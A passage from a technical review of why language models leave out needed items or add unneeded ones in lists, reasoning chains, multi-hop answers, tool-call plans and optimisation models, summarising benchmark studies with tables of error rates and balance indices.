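All these experiments used simple rules, and most used greedy decoding with a single attempt and no reasoning. Most of the models were small or older open ones. Prompt wording also affected the results: the 14B model's listing score on the word problems ranged from 0.46 to 0.57 across four versions of the prompt. Newer models of similar size can list well if they don't have to filter at the same time. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with reasoning off, had to list every pair of a city and a score in passages of about 10,000 tokens. Each passage contained one to ten pairs, and a list passed only if it had each pair exactly once, in order, with the right total. Qwen3-8B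 passed on 297 of 300 passages and Gemma on 229. These results rule out a general inability to finish a short list correctly, but they don't prove that filtering causes the difficulty, because the models and texts differ from those of Chen and colleagues.

### What sets the stopping point

To stop in the right place, a model needs some record of what it has already written. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for that record in Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images as well as text. They showed it a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked it for the letter from every panel with a given shape. The model normally listed them from left to right.

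Gandikota and colleagues then took the model's internal state at the comma after the first letter in one run and copied it into another run that had not yet written anything. In 91% of cases, the second run skipped a panel it should have listed and went on to the next one, so changing the record was enough to cause an omission. Further tests indicated that the record was a position in the image marking how far the list had got, and that the model used it to choose the next panel or stop. These experiments used lists drawn from pictures, and a list drawn from text may depend on another kind of record, such as a count of items.

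Moving the stopping point can also change the balance of errors. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) tests a rule that cuts a saved description at the first sentence end where it has enough words and enough sentences, leaving the earlier text unchanged. As expected, in 240 descriptions by a 32-billion-parameter model, cutting raised the share of correct claims about the image by 1.4 percentage points and lowered the share of important facts mentioned by 4.8 points. The sizes of these changes suggest that the cut sentences contained plenty of true information, so stopping earlier was an inefficient way to remove errors. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the changes were only 0.7 and 0.6 points, and the second was within the margin of error.

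#### Examples in the prompt

In multi-label classification, a text can have several correct labels, such as both "anger" and "fear", and the model has to decide how many to give. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, examined the probabilities that Llama 3 models assigned to the labels at each step. Usually one label had nearly all the probability and the others had almost none, even when the model wrote one of those others next. On a set of tweets labelled from a list of 11 emotions, in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, the label with the second-highest probability was not the next one the model wrote. The models chose one label at a time, with little sign of a plan for the whole set.

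In most settings, the runner-up label had a similar probability whether another label was coming or the list was finished, so a user can't tell from the label scores when a list is about to end. However, Ma and colleagues calculated these probabilities over the labels alone and left out the token that ends the list. Their result leaves open whether the model holds information about the stopping point elsewhere, as Gandikota and colleagues found for images.

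Ma and colleagues found in an experiment that the examples in the prompt affected how many labels the models gave. They put ten worked examples in each prompt and varied how many of them had more than one label. The share of answers with several labels roughly followed the share of such examples. A prompt whose examples all have one label will therefore probably lead a model to omit labels from texts that need two.

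Another approach avoids the stopping decision. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, asks a separate yes-or-no question about each label and keeps the labels whose scores pass a threshold. Raising the threshold can only remove labels. One of Kumar's options sets the threshold so that the average number of labels on 200 checked examples matches the correct average. This corrects the average length, but as with the constant stopping chance, individual lists can still be too long or too short.

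Asking all the questions in one prompt caused a different problem. Kumar used diffusion models, which fill in blanks rather than writing from left to right. The first blank received a "yes" for 99.4% of the texts in one emotion dataset, an extra label that came mostly from the layout of the prompt rather than the texts.

#### Lengths seen in training

Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 models to pick out the premises needed for a conclusion. For example, given "all cats are felines", "all felines are mammals" and "all dogs are mammals", only the first two are needed to conclude that "all cats are mammals". The actual problems used invented words and longer chains. The researchers trained some models without the five longest lengths of each type of inference and tested them only on those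 lengths, then did the same with other models for the five shortest.

For the 7B model, Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into those that lacked a necessary premise and those that had every necessary premise plus some unneeded ones. The remaining errors fit neither group. One model learned from single problems, while the others also saw three solved examples with each problem:

| Training and test examples | Longer inferences: missing | Longer: unneeded | Shorter inferences: missing | Shorter: unneeded |
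|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single problems | 90% | 4% | 23% | 28% |
| Solved examples of trained lengths | 82% | 14% | 53% | 28% |
| Solved examples of tested lengths | 88% | 10% | 37% | 43% |

On inferences longer than those in training, the great majority of errors were missing premises. On inferences shorter than those in training, unneeded premises became much more common, but missing premises still outnumbered them in one of the three set-ups. The percentages are shares of the wrong answers, and the models made more mistakes on the shorter inferences. With single-problem training, accuracy was 81% on unseen longer inferences and 71% on unseen shorter ones.

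Length alone doesn't explain those scores, because the same method reached 94% on the longest inferences and 97% on the shortest when training covered all lengths. The experiment therefore shows that training on the wrong lengths causes errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues infer from the pattern that the models are biased towards the lengths they were trained on. That is plausible, but their counts don't separate chains that end too soon from chains with a gap in the middle, so it is still an inference that training length makes a model stop too early or too late.

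Solved examples of the right length in the prompt helped with inferences both longer and shorter than those in training. Compared with examples of the trained lengths, they raised the 7B model's accuracy from 90% to 97% on the longer inferences and from 76% to 83% on the shorter ones. Like Ma and colleagues' labels, these examples partly offset what the model had learned.

#### Decoding settings

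A user can also shift the balance between extra and missing items without retraining the model or changing the prompt. Staruch and Graliński (2026) did this in *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction* by adjusting the repetition penalty, a setting that makes a token less or more likely if it has already appeared. In grammar correction, each item is an edit, so an extra item is an unnecessary change and a missing item is an uncorrected mistake.

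A repetition penalty of r adjusts the score of every token already in the prompt or the output before the scores become probabilities. It divides positive scores by r and multiplies negative scores by r. Suppose copying the original word scores 10 and replacing it with a new word scores 9.7. At r = 1 the scores don't change, and the model copies the word. At r = 1.05 the score for copying falls to 9.52, so the model replaces the word. A value below 1 rewards copying.

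Staruch and Graliński tested three models on English, German and Ukrainian, with and without task-specific training. Penalty values below 1 generally raised precision and lowered recall, and values above 1 did the reverse, although extreme values could make both worse. For example, a penalty of 0.90 raised the precision of EuroLLM-22B without task-specific training by 11.75 points on Ukrainian. Because only the penalty changed, the experiment shows that decoding can shift a model between making extra edits and missing needed ones.

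In grammar correction, a penalty above 1 adds edits because each edit replaces text that the model would otherwise copy. The same penalty might shorten a list of product names copied from an email, because it makes both the names and the commas between them less likely. That prediction follows from the formula, but Staruch and Graliński tested only grammar correction.

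## Skipped and added steps in reasoning and procedures

The steps of a procedure can come from the user or from the model. A mechanic may paste in a repair manual and ask the model to work through it, or may just ask a question and leave the model to find the steps to the answer. Anyone can spot a missing step when the user supplies the procedure, because they can check the output against it. If the model chose the steps, somebody first has to decide which ones were necessary, and a model that takes more steps may still reach the answer.

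### Following given steps

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models 55,000 arithmetic procedures. Each procedure starts with two numbers and defines new values one at a time, such as S3 = S1 + S2 and then S4 = S3 − S2. The last value is the answer. No step needs more than one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The procedures have 5 to 95 steps, and average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest to 20% on the longest.

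The prompt asked the models to show every step. A program counted the labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on in each output, and classed it as under-execution if there were fewer than in the procedure, exact execution if the numbers matched, and over-execution if there were more. The table gives the change in each share, in percentage points, between 5-step and 95-step procedures for seven of the models:

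| Model | Exact | Too few steps | Too many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −57.0 | +45.8 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −54.0 | +53.8 | +0.2 |
| Magistral Small | −38.1 | +38.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −32.2 | +17.3 | +14.9 |
| Sarvam-30B | −19.7 | +35.9 | −16.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.7 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −1.1 | +38.9 | −37.9 |

All 15 models under-executed more often on the longest procedures. For ten of them, under-execution accounted for almost all of the loss of exact outputs. Nemotron was unusual because its share of exact outputs barely changed, while a large share of its outputs went from too many steps to too few. Over all lengths and models, 281,892 of the stored outputs had too few steps and 11,835 had too many, which gives a balance index of −0.92, counting outputs rather than steps.

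These figures come from counting labels, and an output can have the right number of labels without having every step correct. Only 36.9% of the outputs with the exact count had every step correct. In 8.8% of the outputs with the exact count (about 38,000), fewer than half of the steps had values, often because the model had copied out the lines of the procedure without calculating anything. Conversely, 6.7% of the outputs classed as under-execution (about 19,000) contained every value. Since the first group is about twice as large as the second, the label count probably understates omission.

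The apparent stability of gpt-oss-120b may be a floor effect, because only 15.5% of its outputs showed any intermediate values, which left few visible steps to lose. This was partly due to the prompt, which requested all the steps but also required the output to contain only the tagged answer. The three classes add up to every stored output, so an answer without steps must have counted as under-execution. Yet gpt-oss-120b had the highest accuracy of the 15 models, at 60%, so it may have carried out steps that it did not write down.

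Panda and colleagues also looked for the first wrong step in each output that showed its values. This let them distinguish a gap, where a value is missing but later ones appear, from an early end, where nothing follows. Bertolazzi and colleagues could not make this distinction from their counts of missing premises. Qwen3-4B's first error was a gap in 13.4% of these outputs and an early end in 1.2%. The figures were 0.2% and 3.4% for Magistral Small, and 17.8% and 12.9% for Sarvam-30B. The models therefore seem to lose steps in different ways, and telling Qwen3-4B to keep going would help little.

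Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, and most first errors were neither skipped nor added steps. The share caused by losing track (using the wrong value, swapping two values or skipping a step) rose from 22.5% on the shortest procedures to 36.3% on the longest. The analysis cannot account for all the under-execution because it counts only the first error in each output, so an output that miscalculates step 10 and stops early at step 30 is recorded as an arithmetic slip.

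### Choosing the steps

A multi-hop question needs facts from more than one document. To answer "Why did the founder of Versus die?", a model has to learn from one document that Gianni Versace founded the fashion line Versus, and from another that he was shot. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, defined a hop as a step that takes evidence from a new document, and compared the number of hops in a model's reasoning with the number needed. Human annotators sorted each output into one of seven categories:

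| Hops made | Category |
|---|---|
| As many as needed | All correct |
| As many as needed | Some incorrect |
| Fewer than needed | All correct |
| Fewer than needed | Some incorrect |
| More than needed | Irrelevant hops after the needed ones |
| More than needed | Irrelevant hops before or among the needed ones |
| Any number | Question misunderstood |

The six models were DeepSeek-R1, four smaller models trained on its outputs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They answered questions from the 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue collections. After removing questions whose answers were missing from the supplied text, Yadav and colleagues had 1,080 annotated outputs.

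Extra hops were the most persistent failure across models and datasets. They were most common on HotpotQA, though final answers there were mostly right. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most models made exactly the right hops in around 80% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added the fewest irrelevant hops, while the Qwen-based models, even the larger one, added many. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-based model did about as well as DeepSeek-R1, or better.

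An irrelevant hop is a detour if it comes before or among the needed hops, and a failure to stop if it comes after them. Detours accompanied wrong answers more often than failures to stop did. They were also the main error on MuSiQue questions that needed four hops, where 73% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's outputs and 45% of Claude's were in that category. These percentages and the 9% reported for another model match 8, 5 and 1 out of 11, so there were probably only eleven such questions. Outputs in this category can also omit needed hops. A model that visits six documents when a question needs four has made extra hops, even if it missed one of the four.

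Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025), in *seqBench*, found the opposite tendency in mazes. The model reads a list of facts about connected rooms, locked doors and keys, and must write the actions that lead from the start to the goal. The mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two rooms. As the path became longer, Llama-4 Maverick's precision stayed high but its recall fell steeply, so it was mostly leaving out actions rather than inventing them. A typical failure, seen even in the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, is to skip the detour to collect a key, which leaves the door locked even though every later action may be a correct part of the route.

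The precision and recall curves cover one model, so the evidence that omissions dominate is narrower than the evidence that long paths are hard. All the models tested did worse on longer paths. Ramezanali and colleagues fitted the success rate to a simple curve:

success rate = exp(−L / L₀)

Here L is the number of actions needed and L₀ is a constant for each model, 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. For Gemini, the formula gives 79% success on a path of 20 actions and 31% on a path of 100. A constant risk of about 1.2% per action would produce the same rates, but the actual risk varied with the length of the path. A mistake at step 5 was much more likely on an 80-step path than on a 20-step one. Long tasks therefore seem to make the model more error-prone from the start, which Ramezanali and colleagues attribute to difficulty planning the whole route.

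A single chain can contain both extra and missing steps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models write logical proofs that a program checks line by line. In one problem, GPT-5 had to prove "A and C" from four premises. Its proof took a roundabout route to the easy part, that A implies C, and gave only cursory treatment to the harder part, proving A. It then used A where nothing had established it, so the checker rejected the proof.

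Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that gaps were more common than outright logical errors in the models' proof plans. One plan from DeepSeek-V3 amounted to only "proof by contradiction". In the proofs themselves, some models added extraneous material. Mistral's Magistral often included its search for a proof, with the dead ends, and more than 10% of Claude Opus 4's proofs contained comments such as "Wait" or statements that it was starting again. Arkoudas and Batzoglou did not count the gaps in the plans, so a balance index cannot be calculated from these observations.

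### The same questions with newer models

Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) ran a close variant of the hop analysis on newer models in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They asked each model to break each of the 2,417 questions in MuSiQue's development set into smaller questions, answer them, and draw a graph of which answers depend on which. The table shows how many graphs had too few or too many steps. The count for too many steps includes graphs whose extra steps did no harm to the rest.

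| Model | Too few steps | Too many steps | Balance index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99 | 447 | +0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 153 | 512 | +0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 373 | 319 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 639 | 470 | −0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 506 | 255 | −0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 501 | 155 | −0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 838 | 102 | −0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 815 | 83 | −0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 932 | 41 | −0.92 |

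Every model was given the same task, texts and prompt, so the difference in the direction of error must come from the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 recovered the most needed steps and were the only two that tended towards extra steps rather than missing ones. About half of Claude's graphs with extra steps were of the harmless kind. Some of these may divide the question more finely than the reference does, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a question can have several valid breakdowns.

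With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B produced fewer graphs with extra steps and more with missing steps. Overall quality still improved. The average share of needed steps it recovered rose slightly, from 0.86 to 0.88, and its F1 for steps rose from 0.86 to 0.89.

All these models were given the necessary documents. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) made 19 models look for the evidence themselves. Each of its 1,011 questions starts from one scientific paper and depends on one or two others. The model follows citations, reads sections and picks one of four answers. Reading a section uses 5 of the 30 points available, so a model can read at most six sections.

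GPT-5.3 Codex tended to stop quickly. It answered immediately after reaching the needed paper on 47% of the one-paper questions. On the two-paper questions where it found both papers, it answered immediately after reaching the second one 67% of the time. Answering too soon accounted for 34% to 44% of the cases in which it and GPT-5.4 failed to find both papers. On the one-paper questions, by contrast, Gemini-3 Flash, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7 and two DeepSeek models kept reading after finding the right paper in 61% to 89% of cases.

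Continuing to read after finding the right paper is not necessarily a mistake, since the model has no way to confirm that the paper is the right one. But it did not prevent omissions in these models. Gemini-3 Flash reached both papers on only 50% of the two-paper questions, compared with 75% for Gemini-3 Pro. On 28% of all questions, Flash used up its token allowance before answering. Park and colleagues describe such habits as traits of model families, but the gap between the two Gemini models suggests that users should test the particular model.

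### Why the studies disagree

The main studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Who chooses the steps | What counts as a step | Steps needed | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda and colleagues | User | A numbered label | 5 to 95 | Missing |
| Ramezanali and colleagues | Model | An action in the final path | Up to hundreds | Missing |
| Yadav and colleagues | Model | A new document in the reasoning | 2 to 4 | Extra |
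| Liu and colleagues | Model | A smaller question in a graph | 2 to 4 | Depends on the model |

#### Given or chosen steps

Giving a model its steps seems to make additions rare. Fewer than 2% of the outputs in the arithmetic study had too many steps, and some of those may be due to numbering. One correct output printed by Panda and colleagues labels the two starting numbers as steps 1 and 2, so a five-step procedure ends up with seven labels. Letting a model choose its own steps does not make additions common, however. The maze models chose their own steps and left many out, as did most of the models that drew graphs.

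Liu and colleagues also ran a version in which the model received all the smaller questions with their answers and only had to connect them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the whole graph right on 2,382 of the 2,417 questions, compared with 1,172 when it had to produce everything. Llama-3.1-70B got 1,880 right, compared with 701. Because the steps were supplied, the omissions were now in the connections. In 465 graphs, Llama-3.1-70B replaced a needed connection with a shortcut, often straight to the final question.

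Two 8-billion-parameter models left out a connection to the final question about 46% of the time, in large part because the example in the prompt also lacked one. When the example included the connection, the share of disconnected graphs fell from 47% to 1% for Qwen3-8B and to 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model can therefore leave something out because it is imitating an example, much as the worked examples in Ma and colleagues' prompts affected how many labels a model gave.

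#### Distractors

Yadav and colleagues attribute the extra hops on HotpotQA to irrelevant documents, which give a model something to add. Each HotpotQA question comes with two useful paragraphs and eight distractors. The arithmetic procedures and the mazes used for the precision and recall curves had no distractors, which is consistent with this explanation.

The number of distractor paragraphs explains the results less well within each study. Questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA also come with ten paragraphs, but the models made far fewer extra hops on them. MuSiQue questions come with twenty, yet most of the models in the newer study still produced too few steps. The kind of distractor may matter more than the number, since a paragraph about a similar person is more likely to mislead a model than one about an unrelated town.

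The mazes offer a cleaner test, because Ramezanali and colleagues added distracting facts while keeping everything else the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from over 70% with no distractors to about 20% at the highest level, and the share of the path completed before the first error also fell. However, both measures drop whether a model wanders into a dead end or skips a key. The outputs stayed about as long as before, but their length includes the reasoning as well as the path. The experiment therefore shows that distractors reduce accuracy, but not whether they lead the model to add steps or skip them.

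#### The length of the chain

A two-hop answer can lack at most two hops, but there is no limit on how many it can add. Every HotpotQA question needs exactly two. A 95-step procedure offers many more chances to lose something, and a model may also be biased towards the lengths it saw in training. The graphs give the best test of length, since the same models answered questions of three lengths under the same instructions. The table shows the average number of steps in the model's graph minus the number in the reference:

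| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.05 | −0.62 | −1.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.13 | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.16 | +0.22 | +0.17 |

Llama and Qwen produced slightly too many steps on short chains and too few on long ones, while Claude produced slightly too many at every length. The effect also varied by model in the arithmetic results, where every model moved towards under-execution but by very different amounts.

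Whether models add steps also depends on the type of question. "Are the directors of these two films from the same country?" needs four documents, two for the films and two for the directors, yet Yadav and colleagues found exactly the right hops in 94% to 100% of outputs on questions of this type. The wording specifies what to look up and when to stop. Four models made extra hops in 60% to 70% of their outputs on questions that leave a link unstated, such as one asking for someone's grandchild when the documents mention only fathers and children.

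#### What counts as a step

Suppose a model is asked which of two writers lived longer. It reads an article about each, goes back to the first article twice, and then looks at an article about a third writer. The task needed two hops. The model made three if each different article counts as a hop, but it might have made five if each numbered step counts. A scorer that checks only the final answer would miss the extra steps.

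Yadav and colleagues counted documents in the written reasoning, where a model may explore before it answers. They marked repeated checks within a document separately as overthinking, and found it in 37% to 62% of MuSiQue outputs, depending on the model. Ramezanali and colleagues counted only the actions in the final path, so if a model considered a dozen dead ends and then forgot a key, only the forgotten key would count as an error. This difference alone could produce extra steps in one study and missing steps in the other.

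The unit being scored also affects which questions look hard. Questions about the directors of two films were the easiest when the unit was a document, but they were the hardest for Llama-3.1-70B when Liu and colleagues scored the connections between steps. It recovered only 31% of those connections. The models differed too, but visiting four documents is clearly an easier test than working out how four answers depend on one another.

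Panda and colleagues compared labels with calculated values in the same outputs, but none of these studies counted the steps in a model's reasoning separately from those in its final answer. The closest test is a comparison of Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning. When the model could explore in separate reasoning before drawing the graph, the number of graphs with extra steps fell by about half, from 319 to 155. This drop would be expected if exploration accounts for many of the extra steps found when a scorer counts the reasoning itself, but the result covers only one model on one set of questions.

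## Missing and redundant calls in tool plans

A tool plan is a set of calls to outside programs that a model writes to carry out a request. The model receives the request and a description of each available function. Each call names a function and supplies its inputs, which come from the request or from the output of an earlier call. Extra steps in written reasoning mostly just take time, but an extra call can send a message, print a page or spend money.

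You and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an assistant to record a project update as audio, transcribe the recording, convert the transcript to a PDF and email the PDF to Alice. The correct plan is a chain of four calls, each of which needs the output of the one before. Different errors in this plan would have different effects:

| Error | Change to the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
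| Missing call | No transcription | The converter receives an audio file and probably fails |
| Missing call | No conversion | The plan runs, but Alice gets a plain transcript |
| Redundant call | Also print the transcript | Alice gets the PDF, and the printer wastes paper |
| Repeated call | Transcribe twice | The plan takes longer |
| Repeated call | Send twice | Alice gets the same email twice |
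| Wrong call | Print instead of converting | There is no PDF to send |

ToolRL, an earlier planner that You and colleagues tested, made the error in the last row. It chose the printing function, then sent Alice the unconverted transcript.

The damage depends on the function as well as the type of error. Repeating a search is usually harmless, but repeating a payment can charge the user twice. A missing call that breaks the chain produces an error message, but if the remaining calls still run, the user may not notice that anything is wrong.

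### Separating the two errors

TaskBench's scores from 2023 do not separate missing calls from extra ones, but its results on single-tool requests offer weak evidence of extra calls. On everyday services such as shopping and web search, Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a node F1 of 90.8 on chains but only 52.2 on single-tool requests. A plan with the right tool and two unneeded ones scores 50, so the model may have been padding simple requests, though wrong tools or empty plans could also explain the drop. GPT-4 scored 97.1 on chains and 96.0 on single-tool requests, so any such tendency was not common to all models.

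In *TOOLSCAN*, Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used seven error types, including insufficient calls and repeated calls. They tested 13 models on 150 requests about subjects such as films, patents and spaceflight. Insufficient calls were more common than repeated calls for 11 of the models. GPT-4o's error rates were 41% for insufficient calls and 7% for repeated calls. Llama-3-8B had the opposite tendency, with 42% for insufficient calls and 60% for repeated calls.

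GPT models often answered the first part of a request and stopped. When asked for details of the film "Endgame" and where to stream it in the United States, GPT-4 looked up the film but never called the function for streaming services. Smaller models tended to get stuck in loops, repeating the same call even after it had failed. Kokane and colleagues suggest that these loops often cause models to miss necessary calls. This is plausible because each request had a step limit, and repeated calls use up steps needed for other calls.

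The comparison probably understates over-generation because only exact repeats count as repeated calls, and none of the seven types covers an unnecessary call to a different, real function. Some calls classed as insufficient were actually substitutions, such as searching patents by title when the request gave both a title and a date.

Han, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *NESTOOLS*, described both omitted and redundant tools but did not count them, because the errors usually occurred together. However, they reported precision and recall for 22 models, which reveal the net direction. The balance indices below are estimates that treat these figures as pooled over all requests:

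| Model | Precision | Recall | Balance index (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 71.7 | +0.14 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 70.4 | 75.1 | +0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.6 | 82.8 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 86.2 | +0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 87.9 | 87.2 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.3 | 72.6 | −0.12 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 55.0 | 35.5 | −0.38 |

Thirteen models, including all seven Qwen1.5 models, had higher precision than recall, so they made too few calls overall. Eight made too many, and one scored zero on both measures. Most of the stronger models made close to the right number of calls, perhaps because many of their errors replaced a correct tool with a wrong one. Han and colleagues had supplied five similar tools as decoys for each correct one. The smallest models' missing calls may be partly due to formatting, since these models more often wrote plans that the scorer could not read.

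Han and colleagues also removed connecting words such as "then" and "after that" from the requests. Llama-3.1-8B's precision fell from 65.8 to 59.8, while its recall rose from 71.7 to 73.4. Its excess over the necessary number of calls rose from about 9% to about 23%, and its estimated balance index rose from +0.14 to +0.30. Hiding the type of value that each tool returns had a similar but smaller effect. The model seems to call more tools when it has less information about how they fit together, although this experiment covers only one small model.

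### More tools to choose from

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?*, revised in 2026, varied the number of available tools. The tools were simulated and the patient records synthetic, so a failure could not be due to a faulty tool. To outline an organ on a scan, for example, the model has to call one tool to identify the part of the body, another to identify the type of scan, and a third to draw the outline. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as Zheng and colleagues added irrelevant tools:

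| Tools available | Unneeded calls | Edits from the correct chain | Full chain completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–15 | 9.4% | 0.97 | 85.6% |
| 27–34 | 13.9% | 1.10 | 76.6% |
| 169 | 16.4% | 1.28 | 42.5% |

The first measure, which Zheng and colleagues call the false discovery rate, is the share of calls that go to a kind of tool the task does not require. It rose by about three-quarters from the smallest tool set to the largest. The edit distance also rose, but it counts extra, missing and wrong calls together.

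A rough calculation suggests that unneeded calls account for most of the increase in distance. The eleven kinds of task need 5.2 calls on average. If the model's chains were about that long, unneeded calls rose by about 0.35 per task, from about 0.5 to 0.85, while the distance rose by 0.31. Some of the unneeded calls may have replaced needed ones rather than being added to a complete chain.

The false discovery rate does not count repeated calls as unneeded, even when a model outlines the same organ three times. Zheng and colleagues give no separate rate for missing calls, so the balance index is unknown.

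The share of tasks in which every required step succeeded fell much more sharply, from 85.6% to 42.5%. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the decline to errors in passing data between tools. A call that appears in the right place can still fail because it received the wrong input, so a count of extra and missing calls would not detect these errors.

### When no call is right

If a request needs no tool, the correct plan is empty, so any call is an extra item and no call can be missing. Such requests therefore test only whether a model can refrain from calling a tool.

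A related problem arises when a request needs an unavailable tool. Zheng and colleagues removed necessary tools in some of their tests and found that models were better at recognising that a task was impossible than at identifying what was missing. Kokane and colleagues added irrelevant requirements to 60 requests, and most models then made more calls to nonexistent functions, which are both extra items and fabrications.

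All 1,000 requests in NesTools need several tools, and You and colleagues reduced the number of single-tool requests in their tests. If models add unnecessary calls mainly when a request is simple, as GPT-3.5 Turbo may have done, benchmarks like these will underestimate how often models do so in ordinary use.

### Repairing a plan

Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, tried to correct plans before running them. They trained a graph neural network, a model that passes information along the connections of a graph, to estimate the risk that each tool in a plan is wrong and that each connection skips a step. For training, they damaged correct plans by replacing a tool, deleting steps, or compressing several steps into one. A language model receives the network's estimates and can make up to three edits, choosing from a short list of suitable tools.

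The table shows results for GPT-4o's plans before and after correction, with 500 test requests in each collection. UltraTool is a benchmark with a larger set of tools, and the other three collections come from TaskBench.

| Collection | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Plans exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 79.6 → 82.8 | 55.3 → 60.7 | 34.2% → 43.8% |
| Multimedia | 85.9 → 88.1 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 49.6% → 58.6% |
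| Everyday services | 97.1 → 97.5 | 84.2 → 87.5 | 72.8% → 78.8% |
| UltraTool | 73.1 → 76.9 | 46.4 → 52.8 | 36.8% → 42.8% |

Wrong tools and missing tools showed the clearest reductions, partly because the language model could replace or insert tools but not delete them. A plan with more calls than the reference could never become exactly right. The training plans also contained no redundant calls, and the error analysis groups redundant tools with empty outputs in an "other" category. The results show that many plans had gaps or wrong tools that the system could fix, but not whether GPT-4o tended to make too many calls or too few.

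Simply asking GPT-4o to revise its own plans lowered the share of exactly correct plans on all four collections, including a drop from 72.8% to 48.2% on everyday services. The revised plans in that collection used nearly the same tools but connected them less accurately, so node F1 barely changed while edge F1 fell from 84.2 to 60.1.

### Scorers that ignore extra calls

You et al. check the accuracy of a plan in two stages. A program first looks for a match for every required call, with the same tool and the right inputs. If every required call has a match, the plan passes, whatever else it contains. If a required tool is missing, the plan fails. When the only problem is a difference in wording or values, a language model decides, under instructions to ignore extra calls. Extra calls therefore don't lower accuracy, while one missing call is enough to fail a plan.

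Hao and colleagues also report accuracy on TaskBench data, but they require the tools and connections to match the reference exactly. If the plan for Alice's PDF also prints the transcript, it passes under the rule used by You and colleagues but fails under this one. If it leaves out the conversion, it fails under both. The two accuracy figures are therefore not comparable, and a model that adds calls would look much better under the more lenient rule.

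The two other scores used by You and colleagues do penalise extra calls. Adding the printing function reduces node F1 to 0.89, and leaving out the conversion reduces it to 0.86. But neither score counts repeated calls, so a plan that emails Alice twice would get full marks on both, and on accuracy.

The reward used to train their planner also penalises both errors, though not equally. The planner first lists the kinds of tool that a task needs, and the reward for this list is:

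overlap = matched / (planned + needed − matched)

reward = 6 × (overlap + matched) / (1 + needed) − 3

For a task that needs four tools, a perfect list receives a reward of 3. One extra tool reduces the reward to 2.76, because it lowers only the overlap. One missing tool reduces the reward to 1.5, because it also lowers the number of matches. A missing tool therefore lowers the reward by about six times as much as an extra one, which may lead the planner to include tools that might not be needed.

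A second stage turns this list into actual calls. You et al. trained it partly on lists with a random deletion, insertion or replacement, so that it would learn to correct the planner's mistakes. Without this training, accuracy on everyday services fell from 69.3% to 53.6%. Accuracy ignores extra calls, so the drop does not show whether the training taught the model to remove them.

### Errors in optimisation models

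Language models also leave out needed elements and add unneeded ones when they formulate optimisation problems. Suppose a delivery company wants the cheapest way to serve its customers without overloading its vans. Before software can solve this, someone has to write down the decisions to make, the cost to minimise and the constraints, such as each van's capacity. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ORThought*, had language models write these descriptions and sorted the errors into missing, spurious and incorrect elements. An element is incorrect if the model includes it, as it should, but formulates it wrongly. A badly written constraint therefore counts as one error, not as a missing constraint plus a spurious one. Yang and colleagues counted every error, so one failed problem could contribute several.

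Missing and spurious constraints affect the answer in opposite directions. Without the limit on van capacity, the software may find a plan that is cheaper than any the vans could carry out. A spurious constraint can only raise the minimum cost, leave it unchanged or make the problem unsolvable. In most of these cases the program still runs and returns a number without an error message. Yang and colleagues' system revises its code only when the program fails to run, so it does not catch these mistakes.

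Their measure of success can also miss them, because it compares only the final optimal value with the correct one. If every van would have spare room anyway, leaving out the capacity limit does not change the answer, so the faulty description counts as a success. The same description would give the wrong answer on a day with more parcels.

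## Too many and too few items in information extraction

In information extraction, a model reads a text and returns entities (things the text mentions), fields (answers to fixed questions), or records (several linked values). From a medical paper, it might return the variable "body mass index", a sample size of 412, or a record that body mass index and eye pressure had a correlation of 0.3 among women. The correct items are in the text, so the model does not have to invent a plan, but it still has to decide which items qualify and when it has found them all.

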